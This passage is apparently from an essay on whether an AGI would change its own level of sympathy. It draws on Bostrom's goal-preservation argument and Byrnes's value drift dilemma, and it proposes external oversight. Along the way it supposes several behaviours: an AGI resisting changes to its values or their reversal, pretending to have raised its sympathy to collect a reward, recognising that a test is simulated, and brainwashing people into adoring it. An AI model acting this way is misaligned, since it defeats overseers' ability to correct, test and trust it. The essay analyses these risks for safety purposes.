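If developers are poor judges, an AGI that could edit its own code could perhaps choose w, the strength of its sympathy, but it usually wouldn't want to change it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) explains that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake.

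Suppose an AGI with a w of 1 can relieve 4 units of a patient's distress through effort that it counts as a loss of 6. Helping is worth 4 − 6 = −2 to it, so it does nothing. If it raised w to 2, helping would be worth 8 − 6 = 2, and it would help. But it has to decide whether to raise w while its w is still 1, and by that standard helping each such patient is worth −2. If it expects to meet three of them, raising w is worth −6.

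The same reasoning applies to lowering w. An AGI that cares only about outcomes will protect whatever concern it has, so a kind one will try to stay kind and an indifferent one to stay indifferent. (An AGI that wanted reward for its own sake would behave differently. It might turn its sympathy up at a wedding and down in a hospital.)

Bostrom lists several exceptions, and human behavior provides another. An AGI might endorse more concern than it feels, like someone who thinks he should give more to charity but doesn't. Suppose that on reflection it thinks distress should count double, but its drive has a w of only 1. By the standard it endorses, each patient it neglects is a loss of 2, so it would gain 6 by raising w.

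The AGI might also want to be a certain kind of agent. Bostrom's example is an agent whose goals include being motivated by compassion. Byrnes suggests that people come to take pride in compassion because they learn that compassionate people are good to have around, so they admire compassion and then want to see it in themselves. If becoming more compassionate were worth 8 in pride to the AGI, the change would be worth −6 + 8 = 2.

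Finally, others might reward the AGI for raising w. Bostrom notes that an agent could adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because otherwise nobody would make deals with it. If the AGI's owners offered it extra computing time worth 10, raising w would be worth 4.

| What the AGI cares about | Value to it of raising w from 1 to 2 |
|---|---|
| Outcomes only, by its present values | −6 |
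| Outcomes, with distress counting double on reflection | 6 |
| Outcomes, plus pride in becoming compassionate | 2 |
| Outcomes, plus a reward from its owners | 4 |

The owners' reward works only if they can check w. Otherwise the AGI can pretend to have changed and collect all 10 without spending any effort on patients.

People might take an empathy pill for much the same reasons. A nurse who has grown numb may wish she still felt something for her patients. A man may want to think of himself as kind, or his wife may have asked him to take it. But someone content to be callous has no such reason unless others pay him, and neither does an AGI without social drives. An AGI therefore has its own bootstrapping problem, because it needs some concern for others, or at least a wish to have some, before it has any reason of its own to want more. Pride can also deter people, since a man who already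 thinks he is very kind will see no need for a pill.

People sometimes choose new values. Bostrom describes someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that Approval Reward is the source of the human intuition that it is normal and good for our values to change over the years. If he is right, an AGI with sympathy but no Approval Reward might resist changes to its values much more strongly than we do.

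Sekatskaya argues that such a change is the AGI's own if it comes from the AGI's higher-order goals, fits its stable character, and was not imposed by its programmers. The AGI that endorses more concern than it feels would pass this test, but so would one that valued efficiency above everything and deleted its sympathy to save effort. Her test can show who made the choice, but a freely made choice may still be terrible.

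### Whether the increases would stop

After raising w to 2, the AGI that thought distress should count double would have what it wanted. But stronger sympathy might change its opinion about how much distress should count. Suppose that half of any increase in w carries over into what it endorses:

endorsed weight = 1.5 + 0.5w

When w is 1, the AGI endorses a weight of 2. Once it has raised w to 2, it endorses 2.5, and repeating this step gives 2.75, then 2.875, approaching 3. If the whole increase carried over, so that the endorsed weight was always w + 1, it would rise from 2 to 3 to 4 and so on without limit.

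Nobody knows which of these is closer to what a real AGI would do. It may depend on why the AGI wants to care more. An AGI persuaded that a stranger's pain matters as much as a friend's has a definite goal, but one that simply admires compassion has no obvious place to stop. Rivalry could make stopping even harder, because anyone who wants to be the most compassionate has to keep ahead of the others.

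Persson and Savulescu hope for a milder version of this in humans. They argue that people are so prone to conform that altruism could spread through a community faster and faster. But a self-reinforcing process may have results that nobody intended. In the computer simulation in *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement*, agents that each tried to maximise their own satisfaction could change their society in ways that left everyone less satisfied.

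An AGI might also reach by small steps a setting it would have refused to adopt all at once. Suppose it gains 2 in pride for each unit it adds to w, but would lose 10 by its present values if it added a whole unit at once. The net change is −8, so it refuses. If it adds only 0.1, it gains 0.2 in pride. This smaller step changes about a tenth as many decisions, and they are the closest ones, where helping and not helping were worth almost the same, so each mistake is only about a tenth as bad. The total loss is about 0.1, and the AGI takes the step. It then judges the next step by its new values. If the loss is about the same each time, ten steps add a whole unit to w without the AGI ever doing anything that seemed wrong to it at the time.

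An AGI that looked ahead would notice this and refuse to take the first step. The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue makes a similar argument about gradual changes to social norms. But the AGI would have to keep in mind where the whole series of steps led, even when the next one looked harmless.

### Fixing values or letting them move

Developers could prevent such drift by locking w and firm convictions, such as the belief that torture is bad. They would then face Byrnes's value drift dilemma again, the choice between ruling out moral progress and not knowing what the AGI will come to want. The dilemma applies to how much an AGI cares as well as to whom it cares about. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* uses the phrase "pick your poison" for a closely related choice, whether to keep updating an AGI's desires or stop.

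For a time, Byrnes rejected each plan because of one side of the dilemma, then rejected its replacement because of the other, and he began to feel that no solution existed. He then reasoned that humanity would face the same dilemma even if AGI were impossible, since our descendants' values may change too. He now leans towards leaving an AGI's values free to change. Human societies already live with changing values, and he thinks an AGI could use foresight to preserve the values most important to it. He would also delay part of the problem by having the AGI study new technologies before anyone uses them, but he admits that thinking hard about philosophy might by itself transform the AGI's understanding of the world.

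The human precedent is only partly reassuring. People's values differ, so when one group's values change for the worse, others can object or resist. If a single AGI were more powerful than everyone else, nobody could resist such a change in its values. It would also use its foresight to preserve any mistaken values it considered important.

In a footnote, Byrnes says he believes that his designs, if they worked at all, would remain stable even if the AGI could edit itself or build successors, though he adds that he didn't think about it too carefully. Bostrom's argument supports this claim for an AGI that cares only about outcomes. But Byrnes wants an AGI that also takes pride in its character, and Bostrom lists the wish to be a certain kind of agent as a reason an agent might change its goals. An AGI that was proud of becoming ever more compassionate might therefore be less stable than one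 that was proud of being steadfast.

### Approval when nobody can object

Pride presents another problem if it depends on other people's admiration. The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue says that a superintelligence that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more than any human can now. Strengthening its Approval Reward would make this plan more attractive to it.

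The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone who cannot react, such as Jesus or a cartoon character, and that nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. Byrnes finds a similar motive behind his own honesty, which he thinks comes mainly from wanting to live up to his image of himself as honest and correct, rather than from fear of exposure. When he is tempted to lie, he worries about being caught even if the other person wouldn't much mind the lie. Yet it hardly bothers him to annoy people by disagreeing in public when he is confident that he is right.

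The pessimist suspects that such pride needs occasional contact with real people who might object, since people can go badly wrong in isolation or when they have unchecked power. Byrnes concludes that some motives survive extreme inequality of power, but only if they develop in the right way. Fear of exposure isn't enough, because an AGI that merely feared getting caught would wait until it had a plan good enough to succeed.

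This verdict rests largely on the introspection of one man, who calls himself more neurotic than most and who grew up among people who could catch him misbehaving. People who behave well in secret show that a motive can persist once the risk of exposure is gone, but the motive may have needed that risk to develop.

Byrnes puts most hope in motives that begin with something the AGI enjoys for its own sake. This seems promising for honesty, because an AGI can enjoy understanding things whether or not anyone has power over it. It seems less promising for compassion, which he thinks people learn to admire partly because they benefit from it. An AGI that nobody could help or hurt might never learn to admire it. Developers would probably have to teach the AGI compassion while it was still weak enough to need help, and hope that the lesson lasted.

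### A cautious procedure

Persson and Savulescu think that the more radical a change is, the more cautious we should be, because it is easier to harm than to benefit. They describe a scheme to cool the Earth by spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. Once we started, we couldn't stop without causing a devastating jump in temperature, even if the spraying turned out to be harmful. Countries would also disagree about the right temperature, with China likely to want a lower one than Russia. They might disagree just as much about how sympathetic a powerful AGI should be, and to whom.

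Developers should therefore change an AGI's drives in small, reversible steps. Reversing a step may still be hard, because the AGI may not want them to. After its w has risen from 1 to 2, helping each of the patients in the earlier example is worth 2 to it. Returning w to 1 would mean neglecting them, so the AGI would lose as much from the reversal, by its new values, as it would have lost from the increase by its old ones. Developers could try each change on copies that have no power to resist, and keep the earlier version. They should compare every new version with both the original and the previous one, or they could miss a gradual drift.

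They would need to test for side effects at each step. Sparrow gives two examples from humans: a judge who acquits a plainly guilty defendant out of empathy, and a parent who neglects a child out of excessive concern for justice towards strangers. An AGI's testers could check whether it:

- overrides people's wishes to make them happier
- looks away from suffering that it can't relieve
- gives in to people who fake distress
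- tells people comforting lies

They would have to repeat the tests months later, since learned desires take time to adjust to a new reward, and again whenever the AGI became much more capable. Byrnes says a finished plan would list its assumptions, include a way to test each one, and add extra protection against futures full of suffering. He says his own ideas are very far from that. Safely testing what an AGI would do with power over everybody also seems hard. Developers could simulate such a situation, but the AGI might realise that the power wasn't real.

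Someone other than the AGI should judge the results, because its approval, like its consent, would depend on which values it had at the time. It could still help by predicting what a change would do. The developers shouldn't be the only judges either, since they profit from some settings more than others. An outside body, including people whose lives the AGI would affect, could have the power to halt a change or order it reversed.

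The members of this body would be unenhanced too, so the bootstrapping problem would remain. But they would mainly have to recognise bad results and be willing to act on them, which would be easier than designing a good character from scratch. A drug regulator, similarly, can reject a dangerous medicine without being able to invent a better one. The members would also need authority over every developer. If Byrnes is right that rivals might be only months behind, halting only the most careful company's work would let the others overtake it.
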